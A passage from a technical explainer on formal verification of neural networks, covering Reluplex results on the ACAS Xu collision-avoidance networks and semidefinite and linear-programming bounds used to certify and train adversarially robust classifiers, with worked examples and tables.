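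After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gives neither of the two advisories the property allows and disagrees with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, so the result confirmed a known fault. Katz and colleagues said retraining the network would address it.

Later work supports their view that the fault lay in the network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. They stored the advisories as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that reproduces every entry exactly, and found that property 8 holds on the table for a previous "weak left". But their tables appear to come from a 2020 standard and may differ from those the networks imitated.

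They also compared five of the networks with the tables and found that where a table calls for a turn, the networks give the same advisory only 57% to 70% of the time. Julian and colleagues report 90% to 94% in a similar comparison of their single large network with the original table. Some of the gap may come from changes to the tables, and some from the smaller networks being less accurate.

### A property that 35 networks broke

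Property 2 applies when an intruder is at least 55,947 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five advisories. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test this on the 36 networks for which the previous advisory was a turn, and found a violation on 35. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) used a different exact method and also found violations on at least eleven of them, so the result is not an artifact of Reluplex.

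Katz and colleagues then decided that this behaviour was acceptable and that the property was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away.

A bias towards the previous advisory explains why "clear of conflict" might lose to that advisory, but not why it would come last. The limits in the property may help to explain that. They allow the intruder to be straight ahead, and at 1,145 feet per second the aircraft would cover 55,947 feet in 49 seconds, so this "distant" intruder isn't necessarily harmless. The table also contained a deliberate penalty. After a turn advisory, it marked down "clear of conflict" whenever the two aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, however far apart they still were. Julian and colleagues explain that this stopped the system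 from ending an alert too early. A network that learned from these scores could easily rank "clear of conflict" last. (They later removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output instead.)

The 2026 check of the tables only partly supports blaming the specification. Boniol and colleagues report that property 2 fails on three of the five tables, including both tables for a previous strong turn. But it holds on the two tables for a previous weak turn, and at least 17 of the 35 failing networks correspond to those two tables, so some of their failures could be genuine network errors. The comparison is inexact because the diagrams record only the best advisory, not the worst.

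### From one advisory to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from each other. Reluplex proved that the networks advise a turn in this situation. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees per second will hardly help by then, so the advice the networks gave earlier matters more.

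Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights controlled by the same 45 networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. They started from every possible near mid-air collision, defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the networks' advice could have led there. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. When they found a collision, they replayed it without the rounding.

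Bak and Tran usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one collision, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path, and the networks turn the aircraft back into that path. Random testing seldom finds such cases. It averaged 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulations when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster.

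None of this contradicts the Reluplex results. Katz and colleagues never claimed to have proved that the networks avoid collisions, and they suggested combining their method with an analysis of whole encounters. But engineers who relied on the ten properties alone would have missed these collisions.

### Robustness around five points

In the third experiment, Katz and colleagues chose one network and five arbitrary inputs, and tested whether the advisory stays the same throughout an l-infinity ball around each input. They tried five values of the radius ε.

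| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | SAT, 135 s | SAT, 239 s | SAT, 24 s | UNSAT, 609 s | UNSAT, 57 s |
| Point 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 s | UNSAT, 1,167 s | UNSAT, 285 s | UNSAT, 57 s | UNSAT, 5 s |
| Point 3 | UNSAT, 863 s | UNSAT, 436 s | UNSAT, 99 s | UNSAT, 53 s | UNSAT, 1 s |
| Point 4 | SAT, 2 s | SAT, 977 s | SAT, 1,168 s | UNSAT, 656 s | UNSAT, 7 s |
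| Point 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 s | UNSAT, 4,344 s | UNSAT, 1,331 s | UNSAT, 221 s | UNSAT, 6 s |

For point 5, a ball with ten times the radius took about 2,400 times as long to verify, since it leaves more ReLUs undecided.

A SAT answer here doesn't necessarily reveal a fault. Julian and colleagues rescaled every input to a range of width one. If ε uses the same scale, a radius of 0.1 allows the distance to change by about 6,000 feet, and a well-designed system might well change its advice over such a range. In a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues write that an input deep inside a region with a single correct advisory should have a large safe radius, while even a tiny radius may be acceptable for an input near a boundary. Someone therefore has to choose a suitable radius for each point, and the results don't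 cover untested points.

*Global* robustness would avoid both problems. It requires that for any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a region, every score differs by less than some tolerance. Checking this takes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. The inputs are also no longer confined to a small ball, so the solver can't rely on most ReLUs being fixed as active or inactive. Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

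Katz and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps a fixed central point but compares scores instead of advisories. Every score in the ball must stay within a tolerance of its value at the centre, a requirement that makes sense even next to a boundary between advisories. They tested it on five points of an ACAS Xu network with a radius of 0.018. All five points passed at a tolerance of 0.03, and two failed at 0.01. Dividing each query among five machines made most of the longer runs four to five times faster. One query that ended in a violation ran almost ten times faster (785 seconds instead of 7,548), since all the machines can stop as soon as one finds a violation. How to choose the points, the radius and the tolerance remained an open problem.

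### The case for exact answers

Katz and colleagues argue that methods based on approximation may not meet the standard for certifying safety-critical systems. A regulator has to approve the particular set of weights that will run on an aircraft. Reluplex takes those weights as they are and makes no assumption about how they were trained. Julian and colleagues trained their networks to imitate the table as closely as possible in very little memory, and they did not have to compromise on either goal to make the networks easier to verify.

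Engineers can also state requirements in their own terms. Robustness is a useful requirement when nobody can write down the correct output, as with images of digits. But a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust but useless. Property 3 rules out such a network by forbidding that advice for every combination of distance, direction and speed within the property's limits.

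For the two properties that failed, Reluplex gave the engineers specific violations to examine. It found 35 flight situations that violated property 2. The engineers could compare the networks' scores in those situations with what the system was supposed to do, and they concluded that they had specified the wrong property. A relaxation too loose to settle property 2 would have returned 35 answers of "unknown", with no way to tell whether the bound was loose, the networks were faulty or the property was a mistake. For property 8, the same kind of evidence led the engineers to plan a retraining.

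This argument is weakest where the solver timed out, which happened on property 7 and on four of the networks for property 1. In those cases, the engineers learned no more than they would have from an incomplete method that returned "unknown".

Checking the network that will fly has also remained hypothetical for ACAS Xu. According to Boniol and colleagues, the certified tables are still the reference for the system in operation. Their diagrams reproduce all the advisories in about 12 MB, well below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues were aiming for. But the diagrams leave out the scores, so unlike the networks, they can't yet handle encounters with several intruders.

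## How a semidefinite bound was built into training

Katz and colleagues checked networks that engineers had already trained, whereas Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang wanted to influence the weights during training. Training consists of many small steps. At each one, an optimiser computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the network does badly on some training images, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. For training to make the network robust, the loss has to reflect what an attacker could do to each image, and the optimiser has to compute it many thousands of times.

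### What to minimise

The usual way to train a robust network is *adversarial training*. At each step, an attack such as PGD searches the perturbation ball for an image with high loss, and the optimiser lowers the loss on that image. *Certified defenses against adversarial examples* objects that this minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Where the attack performs poorly, it underestimates that loss, so the optimiser may favour weights that defeat this particular attack but leave the network vulnerable to better ones.

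Something similar happened with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, an early attack that treats the network as linear around the image and takes one step. Several defences relied on the same approximation. They made the scores almost flat at the training images, with sharp bends close by, so this attack failed while stronger ones succeeded. The two-pixel network has a flat spot like this at the point where PGD got stuck, with the left pixel at 0.45 and the right at 0.50. A linear approximation there predicts that no change to the pixels will affect the scores, yet brightening the left pixel by 0.2 changes the label to "marked".

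An exact solver would avoid this problem, and Raghunathan and colleagues grant that an SMT solver is correct whenever it finishes. But its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and they say it takes several hours or more for a single image, even with only a few hundred hidden units. Training would need a separate search at every step. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so at an hour each, one pass through them would take almost seven years. The best exact results they could compare with came from Nicholas Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill, who had analysed ten images on a network with 72 hidden units. At ε = 0.05, six of the ten could be misclassified, including four that the network got wrong without any attack.

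This objection applies to training. Engineers who only want to check a finished network run the search once, and a few days of computing may be acceptable for an aircraft system.

The remaining option is to minimise an upper bound. Its errors are safer because weights for which the bound is loose look worse than they are, so the optimiser tends to move away from them. The bound must be quick to compute and vary smoothly enough with the weights for the optimiser to find changes that lower it.

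### From a linear classifier to the steepest gradient

For a linear classifier, the exact worst case is easy to find. Suppose the margin of the wrong class is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w₁ to w_d. The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, which increases the margin by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

The sum in brackets is the *l1 norm* of the weights, written ‖w‖₁.

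In a neural network, the gradient ∇f plays the part of w. It lists how fast the margin f changes with each pixel, but unlike w it varies from place to place. Using the gradient at the original image x gives the Fast Gradient Sign Method's linear approximation, with the weakness just described. Raghunathan and colleagues instead follow the margin along the straight line from x to the attacker's image x′:

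f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + r(x′ − x))ᵀ (x′ − x) dr.

This equation is exact. No pixel moves by more than ε, so at each point on the line the integrand is at most ε times the l1 norm of the gradient there. The whole line lies inside the ball, which gives

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · (the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ anywhere in the ball).

The bound now holds for every attack, but finding the steepest gradient in the ball is itself intractable in general.

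### Setting the ReLUs free

A network with one hidden layer has a simple gradient. Let A be a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each hidden unit. Its entry A_kj is the weight from pixel k to unit j, multiplied by the difference between unit j's weights on the wrong class and on the correct one. It measures how strongly pixel k affects the margin through unit j when that unit is active. If s_j is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, then the slope of the margin with respect to pixel k is

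A_k1 s₁ + A_k2 s₂ + … + A_km s_m.

Only the values of s depend on the image. Raghunathan and colleagues drop that dependence and let each s_j take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some image in the ball would produce that combination. The absolute value of a number z is the largest value of tz for t between −1 and 1, so the largest possible l1 norm becomes

max tᵀAs, with every t_k in [−1, 1] and every s_j in [0, 1].

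This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem whose objective contains products of pairs of variables.

For the two-pixel network at mid-grey, this step does not loosen the bound. The slopes are s₁ + s₂ for the left pixel and s₁ − s₂ for the right. Their absolute values add up to twice the larger of s₁ and s₂, which is at most 2. The bound on the margin is therefore 2ε − 0.25, which is the true worst case.

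The bound can be much looser for other images. For example, if the left pixel is 0.1, the right pixel is 0.5 and ε is 0.15, both ReLUs stay inactive throughout the ball, so no attack can change the margin from −0.25. The quadratic program doesn't depend on the image and still allows an increase of 2ε, so the bound is +0.05 and gives no certificate. A relaxation that first computes bounds on each ReLU would show that both are inactive and give the exact margin.

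In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) call the maximum of this program a "formal global Lipschitz constant". A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. This one is global because it covers every input, and formal because it includes combinations of active and inactive units that may never occur. It does not depend on the constants added inside each unit, although these help determine which combinations can occur.

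### The likeness to MAXCUT

The quadratic program is still hard to solve. The objective is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so some maximum has every t_k at −1 or 1 and every s_j at 0 or 1. With 500 hidden units, that leaves 2⁵⁰⁰ settings of s to compare. Raghunathan and colleagues compare the problem to MAXCUT, which divides a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In MAXCUT, too, each node's variable takes one of two values, and the objective adds up products of pairs of variables.

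MAXCUT is NP-hard, but in 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed that a semidefinite program approximates it well. Raghunathan and colleagues took the same route. First they rescaled s so that it also runs from −1 to 1, which turns the objective into

½ tᵀA(1 + s),

where 1 stands for a list of ones. Multiplying this out gives a linear term, ½ tᵀa, where a contains the row totals of A, and a product term, ½ tᵀAs. To treat both alike, they put the number 1, all the t's and all the s's into a single list y. The objective is then ¼ yᵀMy, with

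```
              1      t      s
      1   [   0      aᵀ     0   ]
M  =  t   [   a      0      A   ]
      s   [   0      Aᵀ     0   ]
```

The factor is a quarter rather than a half because each term appears twice in M, once on each side of the diagonal.

Unlike the matrix above, the one printed in *Certified defenses against adversarial examples* has the linear term in the entries that link 1 to s, although that term involves t in the quadratic program. If a network's margin is just the second hidden unit of the two-pixel example, max(0, p − q), an attacker who starts from mid-grey and brightens p and darkens q by ε raises the margin by 2ε. The matrix above gives 2ε, but the printed one gives only ε, so a certificate based on the printed matrix could be false. The quadratic program printed just before that matrix is correct, and Wang and colleagues put the linear term in the right place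 when they restate the method.

### From numbers to vectors

The last step is to replace the products of variables by a matrix. Let P be the table of all products y_i y_j. The objective is now a quarter of ⟨M, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of M and P, and this is linear in P. A table built from an actual list y has diagonal entries of at most 1. It is also *positive semidefinite*, which means that one can obtain it by giving each row a vector and taking the dot product of every pair. For a genuine list y, these vectors all lie on one line, so they are really just numbers. The semidefinite program (SDP) drops this last condition and allows vectors that point in any direction. Its bound on the margin is

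f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩, over positive semidefinite P with diagonal entries of at most 1.

The set of permitted matrices is convex, so a standard solver can find the maximum. This maximum may be higher than the true one but never lower, because every genuine list y is still allowed.

The two-pixel network shows what the extra freedom costs. The program now chooses unit vectors e (in place of the number 1), t₁, t₂, s₁ and s₂ to maximise

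½ [t₁·(2e + s₁ + s₂) + t₂·(s₁ − s₂)].

The best t₁ and t₂ point along the vectors they multiply, so the expression to maximize becomes half the length of 2e + s₁ + s₂ plus half the length of s₁ − s₂. If s₁ and s₂ were numbers equal to 1 or −1, either their sum or their difference would be zero. When they are perpendicular vectors, their sum and difference both have length √2. The maximum is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.41, instead of 2.

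Raghunathan and colleagues compare their bound with two simpler ones that multiply together overall sizes of the weight matrices. The *spectral* bound measures a matrix by the most it can stretch a vector, and the *Frobenius* bound by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the mid-grey image, the bounds come out as follows:

| Bound | Largest increase in the margin | Largest ε with a certificate |
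|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 2ε | 0.125 |
| Quadratic program | 2ε | 0.125 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41ε | 0.104 |
| Spectral | 2.83ε | 0.088 |
| Each ReLU relaxed separately | 3ε | 0.083 |
| Frobenius | 4ε | 0.063 |

At ε = 0.10, the SDP gives a certificate with a small margin, whereas relaxing the ReLUs one at a time returned "unknown".

Raghunathan and colleagues did not limit how far the SDP's maximum could exceed the quadratic program's, but Wang and colleagues later did. They used an inequality that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s to show that the SDP's maximum is always less than 1.783 times the quadratic program's. On MNIST networks with 8 and 16 hidden units, small enough for them to try every combination of active and inactive units, the SDP's maximum was about 6% too high. So when the bound is very loose on a particular image, most of the looseness probably comes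 from the earlier steps, which replaced the network's behaviour near that image with its steepest conceivable gradient anywhere.

Because M contains only weights, one SDP per pair of classes works for every image and every ε. Ten digits give 45 pairs. For a network with 784 input pixels and 500 hidden units, P has 1,285 rows, and Raghunathan and colleagues needed about ten minutes to solve each SDP, or about eight hours per network. After that, certifying an image takes little more computation than running the network on it.

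### Any dual variables give a valid bound

Eight hours is acceptable for a finished network but far too long for a single training step. Raghunathan and colleagues got round this with duality. Many maximisation problems have a *dual*, a minimisation problem over new variables whose value is never below the maximum of the original. Here the dual has one variable c_j for each of the D rows of M, and for any choice of c,

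max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_j, 0).

In this formula, diag(c) is the matrix with c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative.

The inequality follows from writing ⟨M, P⟩ as ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σ c_j P_jj. The first part is at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal entries, and that sum is at most D. In the second part, each P_jj lies between 0 and 1, so each term is at most max(c_j, 0). Any c gives a valid upper bound, and the best c makes the two sides of the inequality equal.

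The smallest possible case has one input, one hidden unit and weights of 1, so the margin is max(0, x). The attacker can raise it by at most ε. The list y has three entries, (1, t, s), and M links them in a chain:

```
              1      t      s
      1   [   0      1      0   ]
M  =  t   [   1      0      1   ]
      s   [   0      1      0   ]
```

Setting t and s to 1 gives yᵀMy = 4, so no valid bound can be lower than 4. Multiplying by ε/4 turns each dual value into a bound on the increase in the margin.

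| Dual variables c | Largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c) | Value of the dual | Bound on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 3√2 ≈ 4.24 | 1.06ε |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 1.19 | 4.06 | 1.01ε |
| (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 4 | ε |

Without any optimisation of c, the bound is already only 6% too high. With (1, 2, 1) it is exact.

The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue shows how to improve c. For c = (0, 0, 0) it is (0.5, 0.71, 0.5), and the squares of its entries are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Slightly raising a dual variable lowers the eigenvalue term at a rate of D = 3 times the matching square and raises the other term at a rate of 1. The eigenvalue term falls at a rate of 1.5 for the middle variable, which belongs to t, but only 0.75 for the other two, so only raising the middle one lowers the bound. The optimiser therefore raises it first, as in the second row of the table.

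### Training the weights and the bound together

The same eigenvector also shows how the bound changes when M changes, and M is made of the network's weights. A single eigenvector thus tells the optimiser how to adjust both the weights and the dual variables for one pair of classes. Raghunathan and colleagues minimise

Σ (classification loss on each training image) + Σ ρᵢⱼ [D · λ⁺(Mᵢⱼ − diag(cᵢⱼ)) + Σ max(cᵢⱼ, 0)],

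where the second sum runs over pairs of classes i and j, each with its own matrix and dual variables, and ρᵢⱼ sets how heavily the bound counts for that pair.

Lowering the first part can raise the second. Multiplying all the output weights by ten, for example, would make the network more confident on the training images and could reduce the classification loss, but it would also make the gradients, and therefore the second part, ten times as large. The optimiser has to find weights that let the network separate the digits without responding strongly to small changes in the pixels.

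The program finds the eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it by repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix. This occasionally fails when the two largest eigenvalues are very close, and the program then uses a slower full decomposition instead. Computing one eigenvector for each of the 45 pairs of digits at every training step would still be slow, so at each step the program picks one digit at random and handles only the nine pairs that include it.

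Giving all pairs of digits the same ρ worked reasonably well. But some digits are much easier to confuse than others, and for most images the same few pairs determined whether a certificate existed. So Raghunathan and colleagues increased ρ for those pairs, updating it every 20 passes through the training data. This lowered both the certified error and the attack error.

By the end of training, the dual variables gave almost the same certified error as solving the SDPs in full. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so a certificate was available throughout training, which made it easy to follow progress and compare settings.

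### What the training achieved on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues trained five networks with 500 hidden units each. They trained one normally, two with penalties on the Frobenius or spectral norms of their weights, one adversarially against PGD, and one with the SDP objective. They tested all five on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

At ε = 0.1, the SDP-trained network had a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error of 35%. PGD, restarted from five random points, caused errors on 15% of the images according to the paper's table, or 16% according to its text. The network also resisted two other attacks well, although its training had involved no attacks.

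A certified error of 35% is high for handwritten digits, but the networks trained with the two norm penalties did worse. PGD alone caused errors on more than 35% of the images for both of them, whereas the SDP-trained network's 35% is an upper bound on its error under any attack in the ball.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake introduced a faster exact solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) and later ran it on this network, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images. It often ran out of time, so it could only place the worst-case error between 14.36% and 30.81%. The SDP bound certified 372 of the images on which the solver ran out of time, so combining the two methods lowers the upper limit to about 27%. So the network is robust on more than 7% of the test images even though the SDP bound does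 not certify them. Tjeng and colleagues allowed the attacker only valid brightness values, which may be why their lower limit is slightly below the 15% from PGD.

On the adversarially trained network, PGD caused errors on only 11% of images, fewer than on the SDP-trained network, but the SDP bound was far higher and too loose to be useful. Adversarial training can make the gradient small around realistic images while leaving it large in parts of the input space that contain no digits, and the bound covers those parts too. Raghunathan and colleagues addressed this later in 2018 with their second relaxation, which takes the individual image into account.

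They took the small difference between 11% and 16% under PGD as a sign that the SDP objective reduces robustness only slightly. They thought their network did worse than the best adversarially trained ones mainly because it had a single hidden layer. This reasonably explains its error under attack, but not the gap between 16% and 35%, which depends on how tight the bound is and on attacks that PGD missed.

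### Each bound suits the network trained on it

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had meanwhile developed a similar method using linear programs. They enclose each undecided ReLU in a triangle, as the Planet solver does, and train against the resulting bound. Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would be too slow, so they also use the fact that any dual solution gives a valid bound. They compute one with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network.

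At the Stanford group's request, they trained a network of the same size as the SDP-trained one. Raghunathan and colleagues then applied both bounds to both networks at ε = 0.1:

| Network | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error, SDP bound | Certified error, LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the SDP bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the LP bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network resists PGD reasonably well. The bound used to train it gives a useful certificate, but the other bound certifies almost nothing. An engineer who checked the first network with only the LP bound would therefore find almost no evidence that it was robust.

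The two bounds are loose for different reasons. The LP bound is exact when no ReLU switches between active and inactive within the ball. Raghunathan and colleagues later found that on a typical image about 20% of the hidden units switch in the LP-trained network, compared with 75% in the SDP-trained one. The SDP bound does not depend on how many units switch near an image, but it is loose unless the gradient is small everywhere, which LP training does not enforce.

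Both groups concluded that the bounds complement each other and suggested combining them. But Wong and Kolter's method has the advantage of also working for deeper networks and for convolutional ones, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. They trained a convolutional network with a certified error of 5.8% at ε = 0.1, far below the SDP-trained network's 35%. The SDP derivation depends on the gradient having a simple form when the network has one hidden layer. With more layers, the gradient contains products of three or more variables, which don't fit into a table of pairs.

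### Learning a network that one can verify

Raghunathan and colleagues defend their approach with an analogy from software. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Programmers still produce verified software because they write programs with the proof in mind. Similarly, verifying an arbitrary neural network may always be hard, but a developer can choose to train one that is easy to verify.

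Training a network to suit the bound directly addresses Katz and colleagues' hardness result, which concerns exact answers for arbitrary ReLU networks. In the experiments, the same SDP bound that was useless on an adversarially trained network certified 65% of the test images for a network of the same size trained to suit it. On this view, how loose a bound is on networks trained without it matters much less than how far training can lower it.

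A failed certificate is also more useful during training than afterwards. An engineer learns very little from an answer of "unknown" about a fixed network, but during training the optimiser can use the same loose bound to identify and reduce the weights that contribute most to it. Neither step requires determining whether an attack on a particular image exists.

The analogy has limits. Training against the SDP bound made the network easier to verify with that bound, but not easy to verify in general. Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver averaged 312 seconds per image on it, but less than 4 seconds on an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers and 400 ReLUs. A programmer who writes verifiable code can also usually state what the code should do, whereas the certificate covers only small changes to individual images. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge the need for better specifications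 of robustness and for more expressive networks and certification methods.

Later methods still train against an upper bound but, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes, they mostly compute it with interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than the semidefinite bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that several of these methods perform almost equally well on MNIST when properly tuned.

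## A tighter semidefinite bound for networks trained without it

The two certificates described so far are of little use for a network trained without regard to either. In the Stanford group's second paper, presented at NeurIPS 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues certify *foreign networks*, meaning networks whose training took no account of the bound. As with Reluplex, the weights are fixed before the analysis starts, so training cannot make up for a loose relaxation.

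The second SDP bound describes what every unit computes for inputs in the ball around one image. It works for any number of layers and, unlike the first bound, doesn't use the gradient.

### A ReLU as three conditions

Let x be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and z its output. Then z = max(0, x) holds exactly when

- z(z − x) = 0,
- z ≥ x, and
- z ≥ 0.

The equation has only two solutions, z = 0 and z = x, and the inequalities select the larger. If x is −2, for example, the solutions are 0 and −2, and the last condition rules out −2. Reluplex handles the two cases of a ReLU by repairing and splitting, whereas this formulation puts both into one quadratic equation.

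The limits on a pixel can also be written in quadratic form. A number x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Nothing has been relaxed yet, so the largest margin that meets all these conditions is the true worst case, and it is as hard to find as before.

### From numbers to vectors again

The relaxation comes from the same step as in the first paper. For a single ReLU, put 1, x and z into a list and write down the table P of all their products:

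```
          1      x      z
   1  [   1      x      z   ]
   x  [   x      x²     xz  ]
   z  [   z      xz     z²  ]
```

Every condition above is linear in the entries of this table. For instance, the equation z(z − x) = 0 requires the entry for z² to equal the entry for xz. For a whole network, the table has a row for the number 1, one for each pixel and one for each hidden unit.

A table built from an actual list has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. This condition makes the problem non-convex, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop it and require only that the table be positive semidefinite, as in the first SDP. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that a relaxation of this type is exact if and only if it has a rank-one solution.

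As before, the numbers become vectors. The number 1 becomes a vector e of length 1, and the value that any other vector stands for is its projection onto e, such as x·e. In a real run of the network, all the vectors lie along e. The SDP lets them point elsewhere, within limits that have a simple geometry:

- The range condition keeps the vector x inside a ball with its centre at (l + u)/2 along e and a radius of (u − l)/2.
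- The ReLU equation makes z perpendicular to z − x, so z lies on the sphere that has the line from the origin to x as its diameter.

The point of that sphere furthest along e gives the largest output the SDP allows for a given x:

(x·e + ‖x‖)/2,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector. The true ReLU of a number x is (x + |x|)/2. The relaxation therefore replaces the absolute value of x by the length of a vector, and it overestimates the output by half the difference between them. If x points along e or directly away from it, there is no difference. The further x tilts to the side, the looser the bound becomes.

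This can make the SDP looser than the LP on a single ReLU. Suppose the weighted sum lies between −3 and −1, so the unit is always inactive. A vector with projection −1.75 and length 2 meets the range condition, because (−4)(−1.75) − 3 = 4 = 2². The SDP then allows an output of (−1.75 + 2)/2 = 0.125, while the LP gives exactly 0, the true output. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge that the LP is tighter for a unit in isolation. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues combine the two methods in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, adding linear conditions to the SDP to obtain a tighter bound.

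### Two units that share their inputs

The SDP gains its advantage when several units depend on the same inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the pair of hidden units behind the two-pixel network. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to the two pixels, each between −ε and ε. The task is to maximise z₁ + z₂, where

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum is 2ε, and the LP gives 3ε. For the SDP, adding up the largest outputs of the two units gives

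x₁·e + ½(‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖).

Since the pixel vectors have length at most ε, the first term is at most ε. The two lengths in the brackets are the diagonals of the parallelogram with sides x₁ and x₂. The squares of the diagonals add up to 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖², which is at most 4ε². The sum of the diagonals is largest when they are equal, at √2 ε each. The maximum is therefore (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

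The vectors that reach this maximum have x₁ along e and x₂ perpendicular to it. With e pointing in the direction (1, 0), they are:

| | Vector in the SDP solution | Projection onto e | Most the LP allows | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (ε, 0) | ε | – | ε |
| x₂ | (0, ε) | 0 | – | 0 |
| z₁ | (1.21ε, 0.5ε) | 1.21ε | 1.5ε | ε |
| z₂ | (1.21ε, −0.5ε) | 1.21ε | 1.5ε | ε |

The last two columns give the values when x₁ is ε and x₂ is 0. The second pixel's projection is unchanged, but its vector still has length ε, which lengthens the vectors for both weighted sums.

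The difference between the relaxations is clearer when both inputs are fixed at ε/2, a case that Raghunathan and colleagues plot. The true outputs are then ε and 0. The LP lets z₁ reach 1.5ε and z₂ reach ε at the same time, because it limits each unit separately. The SDP also lets z₁ reach 1.5ε, but only if the vectors x₁ and x₂ are identical, which makes their difference, and therefore z₂, zero. If z₂ instead reaches its own limit of 0.87ε, z₁ must equal its true value of ε.

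At mid-grey, the first SDP bound also allowed an increase of 2.41ε. The two SDP bounds differ on other images. The previous section gave the example of a left pixel at 0.1 and a right pixel at 0.5, where both ReLUs stay inactive for every attack with ε = 0.15. In the new SDP, the two outputs can add up to at most

−0.4 + t + √(0.205 − 0.8t),

where t is the projection of the change to the left pixel. The largest value of this expression is about 0.056, so the bound on the margin is 0.056 − 0.25, or about −0.19. For the two images, the four values of the margin are:

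| Image and radius | True worst case | LP bound | First SDP bound | Second SDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels 0.5, ε = 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Pixels 0.1 and 0.5, ε = 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.11 | −0.19 |

Only the second SDP bound certifies both images, although on the second image it is less accurate than the LP.

The solution that gives 2.41ε also contains a negative product that is impossible in a real network. A ReLU's output is never below its weighted sum, so z₁ − (x₁ + x₂) and z₂ − (x₁ − x₂) can't be negative, and neither can their product. In the SDP solution, the corresponding vectors are (0.21ε, −0.5ε) and (0.21ε, 0.5ε), and their dot product is −0.21ε². Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, study a relaxation that forbids such negative products. In the two-unit example, it allows a strictly smaller set of outputs. On small networks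 with random weights, the 2018 bound became looser as they added units or layers, while the stricter relaxation was exact in all but two instances. They leave open whether it would do as well on larger, trained networks.

### How the gap grows with the number of units

For two units the SDP reduces the LP's maximum from 3ε to 2.41ε, which may not seem like much. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the advantage can grow with the size of the network. They consider a network with d inputs and m hidden units, in which every weight into the hidden layer is 1 or −1 at random and every weight out of it is 1. The ball has radius 1 and its centre at zero. The LP's maximum is then always at least md/2. With very high probability, the SDP's maximum is at most a constant times

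m√d + d√m.

If m and d are equal, the ratio between the two grows in proportion to √d.

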